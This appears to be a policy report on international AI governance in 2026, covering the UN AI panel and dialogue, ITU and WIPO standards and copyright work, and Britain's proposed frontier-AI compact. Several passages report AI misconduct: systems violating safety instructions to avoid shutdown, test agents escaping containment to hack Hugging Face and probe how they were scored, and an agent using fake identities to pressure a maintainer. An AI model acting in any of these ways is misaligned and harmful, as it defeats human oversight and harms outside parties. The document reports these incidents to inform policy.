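The General Assembly appointed the panel by a vote of 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. The other 72 members did not vote, so about 61% of the UN's membership voted in favour.

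The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so her objection applies more to the dialogue, which is supposed to lead to some agreement between governments in 2027, though not to binding rules.

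Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc, asked for international frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries". Six months earlier, Iraq had said on the bloc's behalf that its flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up its priorities, above all help building technical capacity. China also wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

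These priorities help explain why the bloc prefers the UN to the summits. Developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly, and the resolution ties the dialogue to the UN's development goals and to closing digital divides. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments focused much more on testing models that few of these countries could build or examine.

Britain did not support the American objection, but its representative set conditions for trusting the panel. He urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those procedures. The European Union also stressed scientific independence.

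### The panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The panel found that AI agents had become much more capable but that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. In laboratory tests, systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The panel also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lacked the expertise to assess frontier models. They therefore depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt".

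The report acknowledges uncertainty about whether AI's effects on particular tasks will raise productivity across whole economies, and about how far AI increases the risk of an intentionally created pandemic. It also finds little evidence about whether existing rules and voluntary codes work.

At the launch, Bengio described recursive self-improvement as a plausible scenario. He said that companies already use AI to write most of the code for their next models, and that if AI matched the best human researchers, each version could design a better successor. Some people in the companies thought this could be 18 months to two years away, but Bengio said he did not know. He wanted governments to make decisions that would still be sensible if progress stalled.

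In a United Nations recording of the same event, Ressa called the findings a floor, the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. The report's disclaimer makes a weaker claim, that there was "broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. The panel has Chinese, American, Russian and Iranian members, but Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work.

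Journalists repeatedly asked why the panel had not recommended anything, such as an international body to check models before release. Bengio answered that scientists should establish the facts and governments should decide what they want, because mixing the two distorts the facts. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. An AFP reporter objected that decades of describing climate science had not led governments to do enough. Bengio replied that many scientists, including himself and Ressa, were active in policy debates outside the panel.

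The panel did not fully maintain this separation. In its discussion of open-source models, it wrote that bodies like the UN "can play a critical role in coordinating global standards". This is close to a recommendation, and it favours the organisation that created the panel.

### The Global Dialogue and its first meeting

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments take part alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The resolution lists seven subjects, including safe systems, capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight and open-source models.

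The dialogue has very little decision-making power. Each meeting ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, not a text negotiated by governments. The co-chairs of the second dialogue will also hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the review of the Compact. Ressa told journalists that the first dialogue would produce policy prescriptions, but the resolution provides only for discussion.

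The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the same week as the ITU's AI for Good summit. Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reported that it attracted more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries. The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

Organisations and individuals had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. According to the UN press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), carried by EIN Presswire, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The wider agendas in Paris and New Delhi therefore seem to reflect what many governments want, not just the preferences of the two hosts.

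Guterres used the meeting to propose an AI Child Safety Pledge. He also condemned autonomous weapons, although the dialogue covers only civil uses of AI. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said a proposed UN fund for AI would have to wait until at least September. Guterres had asked in New Delhi for $3 billion, but she thought it too early to discuss figures.

Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the dialogue had "called for" such a system. Since the dialogue adopts no joint text, this probably describes the speeches. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), the second dialogue will be in New York in May 2027. That is about a month before the next AI summit, in Geneva.

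### The argument for universal membership

Every UN member can attend the dialogue, whereas a summit's host chooses whom to invite. The UN argues in its press release that open attendance corrects an imbalance, because countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say.

Including every country also has practical benefits. A person can use an open-weight model for a cyberattack from almost any country, and the victims may be anywhere. If 30 countries agree on strict rules, a developer or attacker can avoid them by operating in one of the more than 160 other UN members. Governments that cannot test models themselves also need a source of information they trust, and they may trust a panel their own representatives appointed more than one commissioned by Britain.

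The main difficulty is that most UN members have little influence over developers. The panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, so an agreement among the other 191 UN members would cover only 10% of that capacity. Universal membership includes both countries in the discussions but cannot make them accept a rule.

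Agreement also becomes harder with each additional government. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Baerbock said agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". At the dialogue, she suggested that willing countries from different regions should act first, as they have on climate change. That would be faster, but those countries would write the first rules without the others, giving up the UN's main advantage at the start.

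### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. The 15-member Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. The Council can also discuss military AI, which the panel and the dialogue cannot.

Britain had chaired the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit, and the Council had returned to the subject in 2024 and 2025. France chaired the new meeting.

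Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He wanted governments accountable to their people to shape those decisions, and said this would require international cooperation. Amodei warned that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists what he asked for:

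- agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons
- common standards for testing models
- stronger systems for evaluation and verification
- international reporting of serious safety incidents

Most of these requests go beyond what the summits have produced, and solving a prisoner's dilemma requires verification. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause because its competitors might not pause too.

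Bengio, who also addressed the Council, said governments should not accept companies' claim that they are "trapped in a race", because the race results from the companies' own choices. During an OpenAI test, AI agents had broken into the platform of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the company, told the Council that open tools were important for defending against such attacks, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026).

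The governments still disagreed widely on how to regulate AI. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of his country's G20 presidency in 2027. The French foreign minister wanted an international framework to regulate AI.

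News reports of the meeting mention no resolution or joint statement. A binding one was unlikely, since President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Separately, Washington and Beijing were considering a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). This was the closest thing to Amodei's incident reporting under discussion.

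### The panel and the International AI Safety Report

Bengio now leads two international reviews of the evidence on AI, the UN panel's and the one that ministers commissioned at Bletchley.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its mandate | Ministers at Bletchley | UN General Assembly |
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes and the Assembly appoints |
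| Countries represented | 29, on the 2026 advisory panel | 37, among the members |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in civil use |
| Policy recommendations | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Time from mandate to first report | About 6 months | About 10 months |

The panel has a stronger claim to represent the whole world than the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, because the General Assembly created the panel and its candidates came from an open call. The US government currently supports neither, having voted against appointing the panel's members and dropped out of the report's 2026 edition.

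The comparison on speed is closer than the UN's reputation suggests. Ressa said the members wrote their report in about a month and a half, though Xinhua reported three months. But governments had taken almost a year to turn the Compact into a resolution, and nearly six months more to appoint the panel. The members could also draw on existing work, such as the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which appears twice in their list of references, perhaps because they were rushed.

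The two reviews overlap most on frontier models' capabilities, cyberattacks and loss of control. The panel also covers much that Bengio's other report leaves out, such as farming, culture, children's safety and human rights. Bengio had narrowed its 2026 edition partly to complement the panel.

The panel's members emphasise different parts of its work. Ressa spoke at the launch about disinformation and the concentration of power. Song Haitao, one of the two Chinese members, said at the dialogue that poorer countries lacked the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards.

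Bengio linked these concerns to the frontier risks in his other report. If AI stops improving soon, he said, other countries can catch up and the gap between rich and poor matters less. If it keeps improving exponentially, the progress that makes AI harder to control will also widen that gap. A government that cares mainly about access therefore has a reason to follow the evidence on frontier capabilities.

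This overlap could be useful if the two groups checked each other's conclusions, but they are less independent than they appear because Bengio leads both and one cites the other. No rule divides the work between them. The General Assembly's resolution does not mention the International AI Safety Report, so another chair could widen that report again, and the panel could spend more time on frontier risks.

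## The ITU and WIPO in AI governance

Two older UN agencies in Geneva also work on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) serves with UNESCO and the UN's technology office as the secretariat for the UN's AI panel and dialogue. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) deals with copyright, patents and related rights. Unlike the summits, both agencies administer binding treaties, but those treaties cover radio waves and intellectual property, not the safety of AI models.

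### What each agency can do

The ITU has 194 member states. Its three main jobs are coordinating radio frequencies and satellite orbits, setting technical standards, and helping countries develop their networks (Business News This Week, 2026). Its strongest powers are over radio. Under a treaty called the Radio Regulations, countries follow common rules so that their transmitters and satellites do not interfere with each other. An independent 12-member board approves procedures for applying the treaty and considers appeals when countries disagree (Business News This Week, *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*, 2026), an arrangement that has no equivalent for frontier AI.

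The ITU's standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary, but companies often follow them because a phone that doesn't meet them may not connect to the network. That incentive is much weaker for AI safety, since a chatbot works just as well if its developer ignores a safety standard.

WIPO administers more than 25 treaties. The most important one for AI is the Berne Convention of 1886, which requires each member country to protect the works of authors from other member countries. WIPO can host negotiations on a new treaty and advise governments, but it can't order a company to license a book, and it can't decide whether a country's exceptions to copyright are too broad.

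### How an AI standard becomes a Recommendation

ITU's *Artificial intelligence generated content* (F.748.56, 2025) describes how systems that generate text, images, sound or video should be organised. Three Chinese companies, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, supported the proposal. It went to the multimedia group, Study Group 21, where company engineers and government officials draft texts together. The group also kept in touch with the AI committee of ISO and IEC, two other standards bodies.

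A study group approves most technical texts through a fast procedure that ends with a last call for comments. Texts that might affect regulation usually go through a slower one, as F.748.56 did. The group first "determines" that a draft is ready, the ITU consults member states, and the group approves the text at a later meeting if no member state present objects. Study Group 21 approved F.748.56 on 17 October 2025. The ITU posted the English version on 16 January 2026 and the Arabic one in April.

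F.748.56 divides a system into three layers: data, cloud platforms and computing at the bottom, models in the middle, and applications at the top. An application may work in one medium, such as by turning a photograph into a painting, or combine several, such as by making a picture from a written description. According to ITU, the Recommendation also covers ways to test and measure what the models can do. A buyer could use it to compare two image generators, but it does not provide a method for marking the images they produce.

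Another proposal, the ITU's *Implementation guidelines for digital watermarking* (X.2210), would have helped with that. A digital watermark is a signal, often invisible, that software adds to a file and can later detect. The draft covered images, video, sound, documents and AI-generated content, and explained how to choose and apply a watermarking method. Alibaba, Ant Group and China Mobile supported it.

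The proposal entered the work programme in March 2024, and Study Group 17, which handles security, judged the draft ready in December 2025. On 10 June 2026 the group approved ten of 11 texts but not X.2210, according to ITU's *TSB Circular 142* (2026), which gives no reason. One member state can block a text under this procedure, so the result does not show that most members opposed X.2210.

Others at the ITU are working on authentication, which identifies genuine media instead of marking artificial media. ITU's *Framework for authentication of multimedia content* (2024) is a draft supported by Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute. Suppose a broadcaster releases a video of a minister's speech. Under the draft, the check would work like this:

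1. The broadcaster's software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the video data.
2. It signs the hash with a private key that only the broadcaster has.
3. The viewer's software gets the matching public key from a trusted third party, which confirms that the key belongs to the broadcaster.
4. It calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check it against the signature.

The check fails if even one frame in the signed part has changed. A successful check shows who released the video and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the minister told the truth or that the broadcaster made the video without AI. A missing signature shows even less, because most genuine videos lack one. Ordinary compression also changes the data, so a social media platform that compressed the video would need to preserve the original or sign its own version.

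| ITU text | Purpose | Supporting members | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| F.748.56 | Structure and testing of systems that generate content | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | In force since October 2025 |
| X.2210 | Guidance on digital watermarks | Alibaba, Ant Group, China Mobile | Failed to win approval in June 2026 |
| H.MMAuth | Digital signatures for media | Fraunhofer HHI | Under study in September 2026 |
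| HSTP-MMAuth | Technical paper on authentication, from production to viewing | Dolby, Fraunhofer HHI | Study group agreed it in July 2026 |

By autumn 2026, the ITU had published a general framework for AI-generated content, but not its watermarking guidelines or its signature standard. ISO and IEC were ahead of it. According to JPEG, in January 2025 they published the first part of JPEG Trust, a standard for recording where an image came from and how people have changed it.

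The ITU's near-universal membership also overstates how many countries write its standards. ITU (2026) counted 509 participants from 35 countries at Study Group 21's July meeting, fewer than a fifth of its member states. Small countries may lack engineers to send, so companies that can afford to attend every meeting have a large influence on the drafts.

### AI for Good and cooperation with ISO and IEC

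The ITU's best-known AI project is AI for Good, which it leads with the support of more than 50 UN partners. The programme looks for practical uses of AI and includes an annual summit in Geneva, a start-up competition, and training. According to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), more than 11,000 people from 169 countries took part in the 2025 summit and the UN digital conference held with it.

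The ITU runs this summit every year, separately from the series that began at Bletchley. It is more a showcase and training event than a negotiation between governments. In 2026 it opened on the second day of the UN's first dialogue on AI governance.

Much of the ITU's other AI work also helps countries use the technology. One tool has mapped places in 33 countries where people can't receive emergency alerts by mobile phone. Another project, with the UN's food agency, uses AI to advise small farmers in Lesotho. The ITU also teaches officials about AI law, ethics and cybersecurity, and helps them draft five-year plans for governing AI. This training could help with the lack of expertise that the UN panel found in most countries, but it would not by itself prepare a government to test a frontier model.

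The ITU counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, but that figure includes unfinished ones. Many cover narrow subjects, such as predicting the quality of a phone connection or inspecting power grid equipment.

The ITU works with ISO and IEC through the World Standards Cooperation. Together they have built a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications, including some from the engineering organisation IEEE. Governments and companies can use it to look for an existing standard before writing a new one.

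The three bodies also lead a collaboration on AI and authentic media. It grew out of a workshop on deepfakes and watermarking at the AI for Good summit on 31 May 2024 (ITU, 2024). By July 2025 it had produced two papers. According to Security World Market's *Underscoring the power of standards in AI governance*, one surveys existing standards and the other advises lawmakers on using them. The participants want users to always be able to tell where AI-generated or altered content came from.

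The ITU appealed more directly to companies that month. Free Malaysia Today's *UN report urges stronger measures to detect AI-driven deepfakes* (2025) says that the agency urged them to use advanced tools to detect deepfakes, citing the risks of fraud and election interference. The ITU also wanted social media platforms to verify images and videos before people shared them, though it could not require either measure.

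In December 2025 the three organisations' annual AI standards summit adopted a "Seoul Statement", which is unrelated to the texts governments endorsed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

### The dispute over the ITU's role

At their 2022 conference in Bucharest, the ITU's members adopted the agency's first resolution devoted to AI, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). They told the agency to work on AI "within its mandate and core competencies" and gave it two main tasks: using AI to make telecommunications more efficient and building networks that support AI. They also required a yearly report on its AI work.

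Some participants wanted clear limits on the ITU's work on AI. USCIB, an American business group, was wary of the ITU taking on AI because overly broad policies could stifle innovation and favour particular technologies, but it accepted a resolution on how AI could improve telecommunications. CEPT's *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) also tied European governments' draft to telecommunications, though the draft included the UN's development goals.

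Another reason for caution was that campaigners and independent researchers could lose influence if governments moved AI policy to the ITU from more open forums. Companies and universities can join the ITU's technical work, but only governments vote at its main conference. *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*, by the civil society group Global Partners Digital, describes how members rejected attempts to open more discussions to outsiders.

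Governments that wanted a larger role for the ITU stressed what it could do for developing countries. Egypt used the ITU's 2025 development conference in Baku to propose a resolution on technical help and training in AI. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that Egypt answered concerns from regional groups and individual countries before members adopted the resolution. The site calls it a "binding recommendation", which is misleading because the resolution directs the ITU's work and does not bind national regulators.

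The 2022 resolution was less restrictive than its main clause suggests, because it also required the Secretary-General to continue AI for Good with other UN agencies, and that programme already covered subjects far from telecommunications. Members passed further AI resolutions in New Delhi in 2024 and in Baku in 2025. By the end of 2025, an internal review had listed more than 100 AI activities, and the Secretary-General then asked for more money to sustain and expand them.

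Critics reasonably complain that the ITU's role has grown faster than its original AI mandate, but most of the growth has been in training, events and development projects, which do not give the ITU control over AI companies. The stronger objection is that several UN agencies may do the same work. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* records that in a wider UN review of digital policy, some governments wanted more AI training for officials while others feared duplication.

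### What governments agreed in Doha

The ITU's members held their next main conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The 179 member states taking part agreed by consensus on priorities for the agency, according to IT-Online (2026). On AI, the ITU is to:

- promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, meaning that different systems can work together
- support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient communications technology
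- help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI

Other priorities include AI in towns and villages and the risks new technology poses to children. InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026) reports that members also approved strategic and financial plans for 2028–2031. The Doha decisions are more practical than most summit declarations because they determine what a permanent organisation will work on and how much it can spend.

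The priorities emphasize international AI standards more than the 2022 resolution did. But they still connect that work to communications technology, so governments can continue to disagree about whether the ITU should write standards for AI in general.

The decisions were also more specific about AI than the outcome of the ITU's policy forum in the Bahamas two months earlier. The forum adopted five non-binding opinions (IT-Online, 2026), none of them specifically about AI.

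The published Doha priorities do not include dangerous capabilities, loss of control or testing before release. Agreement among 179 countries on standards and training is therefore weak evidence that they could agree on limits for frontier developers. Britain, China and the United States will have seats on the ITU's 48-member Council from 2027 to 2030, which will allow them to influence how the agency carries out the plans.

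### WIPO's talks on AI

WIPO began a series of public meetings on AI in 2019 and later widened it into the Conversation on Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies. Governments, companies, artists and lawyers use the meetings to compare laws and experiences, not to negotiate a treaty. The Conversation's two sessions in 2024 covered the two main questions about generative AI and copyright, which are whether developers may train on protected works without permission and who, if anyone, owns what a model produces.

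The Berne Convention does not directly settle the first question. It allows countries to make exceptions to an author's right to control copying, but only in special cases, and only if the exception does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Developers can argue that a model learns patterns from a novel and does not replace it. Authors can reply that selling licences for training is a normal way to earn money from a novel, and that a model's output may compete with their books. Governments have interpreted these conditions differently, and WIPO has no court to settle the disagreement.

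A new treaty would probably take many years. WIPO's members began discussing better protection for broadcasters in 1998 and were still negotiating it in 2025.

WIPO also has a technical forum, the AI Infrastructure Interchange, where experts discuss the tools that creators and developers would need under almost any set of rules. For example, a photographer may put a notice on her website telling AI developers not to use her pictures. A developer's software may respect the notice but find the same picture on another site that has no notice. An identifier attached to the picture itself and linked to a register of owners' wishes could solve this problem, but only if copies kept the identifier and developers checked the register.

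National laws on ownership differ too. When a computer generates a work with no human author, British copyright law can treat the person who made the necessary arrangements as its author. American courts and the US Copyright Office require a human author, so a picture made entirely by a machine may be protected in Britain but not in the United States. Patent law is more consistent. Courts in both countries have refused to accept an AI system as an inventor, but a person who meets the legal test for an inventor may still patent an invention made with AI's help.

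### Britain's copyright dispute

British law allows people to copy works for computer analysis without permission only if they are doing non-commercial research. In December 2024 the UK government proposed a wider copyright exception in a public consultation. Commercial developers would be able to train on any work they had lawful access to, unless the owner opted out. They would also have to disclose more about what they had used.

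Many musicians, writers and newspapers objected. They wanted developers to ask permission first and pay, and doubted that creators could opt out effectively when copies of their work were all over the internet. AI companies argued that licensing vast numbers of works one by one was impractical and that they would train their models elsewhere if Britain required licences.

The dispute then delayed a data bill in Parliament. The House of Lords voted several times to make developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used, and the House of Commons rejected the proposal each time. The resulting law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, omitted that duty but required the government to report on copyright and AI and to assess the economic effects of its options. Ministers later backed away from the opt-out plan.

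Other jurisdictions had already made different choices.

| Jurisdiction | Commercial training on copyrighted works |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Copying generally needs permission |
| European Union | Allowed for lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out |
| Japan | Broadly allowed for data analysis, unless it unreasonably harms the owner |
| United States | Depends on "fair use", which courts judge case by case |

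These rules conflict because copyright is territorial. If a developer copies British novels onto computers in Tokyo, Japanese law governs that copying, and the developer can then offer the model to customers in London. British novelists would gain little from strict rules on training in Britain unless the rules also covered models trained abroad.

The picture agency Getty Images ran into this problem when it sued Stability AI in London over an image generator. During the trial, it dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Getty also argued that the model itself was an unlawful copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model did not store Getty's pictures, but later allowed Getty to appeal on that point.

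A week after the High Court's ruling, a court in Munich reached a different conclusion, holding that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because they had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them. The technology and evidence in the two cases differed, so the rulings do not directly contradict each other, but a developer could not safely assume that a model lawful in London would be lawful in Munich.

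The EU has tried to apply its rules to developers abroad. Under the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' opt-outs. The EU intends the copyright requirement to apply wherever the company trains the model. A company may find it easiest to follow these rules everywhere, in which case the EU would in effect set them for other countries too.

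Each government may want creators to be paid but fear that developers will move to a country with looser rules. A common minimum standard would reduce that fear. WIPO is the obvious place to negotiate one, but countries that expect to gain from looser rules have little reason to agree.

### What Britain wants from the two agencies

Britain's 2023 International Technology Strategy supported technical standards written with industry, researchers and civil society as well as governments. This gives Britain a reason to favour a limited role for the ITU in AI, since ISO, IEC and industry groups already write many of the standards. Britain also belongs to the European group that tied its 2022 draft resolution to telecommunications.

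Britain takes part in the ITU's AI work. An official from its technology department was a vice-chair of Study Group 21 in July 2026, under a chair from Huawei. This lets Britain object to texts it considers too broad, and under the slower approval procedure it has a veto if its representatives attend.

In its 2024 consultation on copyright, the British government set out three aims: to give creators control and payment, to give developers access to good training data, and to make developers more transparent. It also wanted British rules to work alongside those of other countries. Britain can pursue this compatibility at WIPO, but promoting a British model abroad is hard while Parliament and the creative industries are still arguing about it.

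### Where this work meets frontier AI safety

The two agencies' work is most useful for frontier safety when it helps people find out where content came from, what went into a model, or which system took an action.

Watermarks and signatures help counter AI-generated disinformation, one of the governments' worries at Bletchley. A common format would let a platform recognise labels from many developers. But a criminal can choose an open-weight model that adds no label. Labelling also does not stop a model from giving harmful answers, such as help with making a biological weapon.

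Disclosure of training data helps both copyright holders and safety testers, but they need different information. A novelist wants to know whether a developer used her books. A safety tester wants to know whether the data included detailed instructions for making a pathogen, and whether the developer removed them before training. A public summary of the main sources could help the novelist but still be too general for the tester. A very detailed public list could direct attackers to dangerous material, so governments may need confidential disclosure for safety as well as public disclosure for copyright.

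The ITU could also give governments common terms and ways of describing tests. In December 2025 it approved a framework for assessing general-purpose models, which it calls foundation models. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026) describes the framework as a way to evaluate performance, reliability and security. This is closer to the AI safety institutes' work than standards on watermarks are. But laboratories that follow the same general framework can still get different results, as the institutes did when they ran the same public tests on one model.

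The ITU's newest relevant work concerns AI agents. In the ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026), Study Group 17 reports that it has set up a group on trust and identity for people and agents, and has started work on a standard way to describe an agent's identity. Such a standard could help a website identify which agent was using it and who was responsible for that agent. It would have helped less in AISI's July incident, in which an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, because an agent pretending to be a person will not show its credentials unless the website requires everyone to prove who they are.

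Neither agency has set limits on dangerous capabilities or decided what should happen if a developer loses control of a model. The ITU's security work mostly aims to protect systems and their users from attack, not to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. An academic group that advises the ITU is writing a report that will cover artificial general intelligence, but the report will not give the agency authority over developers. WIPO's treaties concern who may use a work or invention, so a dangerous model can comply with all of them.

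### Who coordinates it with the summits

No organization is responsible for coordinating the ITU's and WIPO's work with the summits. The closest equivalent within the UN is a working group on AI, led by the ITU and UNESCO, that covers more than 60 UN bodies. It has compiled a public database of over 800 UN AI projects. But summit hosts set their own agendas, and the group has no authority over them or the network of AI safety institutes.

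On the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, UN officials informally consulted companies, researchers and others about the global dialogue. In its 2026 report on AI, the ITU describes this consultation and its own work with ISO, IEC and many UN agencies, but does not mention the institutes' network or the companies' Seoul commitments.

A single British department was once responsible for AISI, for British policy at the ITU and for the Intellectual Property Office, which represents the country at WIPO. AISI became part of the prime minister's office in July 2026.

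The institutes' testing guidance could still reach the ITU through one of their governments. Britain, for example, could propose parts of it to a study group, as companies did with watermarking. A Recommendation would make the guidance available to every ITU member, including China, which does not belong to the network. Under the slower procedure, China or any other member state that attended could block the Recommendation.

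## The proposed Manchester Compact and other plans for a frontier AI agreement

In the second half of 2026, several governments proposed agreements that would deal directly with dangerous models, something neither the ITU nor WIPO does. Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree in November 2027. The G20's members are 19 large economies, including the United States and China, plus the European Union and the African Union.

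### The incidents behind the diplomacy

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought the main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. AISI also had an incident the same month.

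Governments at Bletchley had discussed loss of control as a possibility, and now there were real cases with victims outside the companies. All of the cases happened during testing, but they showed that a developer could lose track of its agents for long enough to harm someone else.

Some people building the models wanted to slow down. Fortune (2026) described a July letter in which AI company staff asked for a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. It also mentioned the long-held worry that a pause would give China an advantage, and reported that some experts favour a deal similar to nuclear arms control. In September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all supported slowing AI's development. These calls put pressure on governments because a company can slow its own work but cannot inspect its competitors.

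In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD asking for a treaty on superintelligence. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes him as wanting "a safety first approach", not a ban on innovation.

### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham set out his plan on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of House of Commons committees question the prime minister. He wanted governments to agree on four guardrails and on the core principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The first two columns of the table follow 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

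| Guardrail | What it means | What Burnham has not specified |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | What evidence would prove this |
| Transparency | Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | What they must disclose, to whom and how soon |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Whether a developer must let them in |
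| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | How anyone would measure this |

The second and third guardrails resemble promises that companies made in Seoul. They would differ if governments made them compulsory, but Burnham has so far asked companies to cooperate without saying that the Compact would compel them. He offered AISI's help with independent evaluation, but AISI cannot require companies to provide their models. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cited reports in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

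Stuart Harvey, the head of the data company Datactics, told ITPro that developers were unlikely to become more transparent voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. This would be stronger than anything in the four guardrails, though a developer could respond by keeping its newest models out of Britain.

The fourth guardrail combines sharing the benefits of AI with preventing misuse. It may help win over G20 members such as India, which made access the main subject of the New Delhi summit. It is also the vaguest of the four, and a government could claim to meet it with almost any AI programme.

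Burnham announced measures that do not depend on other countries. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and AISI will offer its expertise to other governments. The Budget added £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

### What AISI told the prime minister

Burnham based his warning on a four-page letter from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (AI Security Institute, 2026). The letter is dated 29 November, and the government published it on 30 November, the day of the committee hearing.

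The letter is about recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI doing this without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". Their main conclusion was that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They said they believed this but "remain highly uncertain".

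The directors expressed less doubt that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". They knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This makes the first guardrail hard to put into practice. If nobody has a method that reliably keeps a much more capable system under control, a government cannot require developers to use one. It could instead require them to show that a particular model is controllable before building a stronger one, but some might then have to stop.

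UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which draws on a report by Politico, adds that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun. An agreement triggered when a model crosses a risk threshold could therefore take effect too late. Setting the threshold well below the dangerous level would remedy this, but it would also restrict some models that would have turned out to be harmless.

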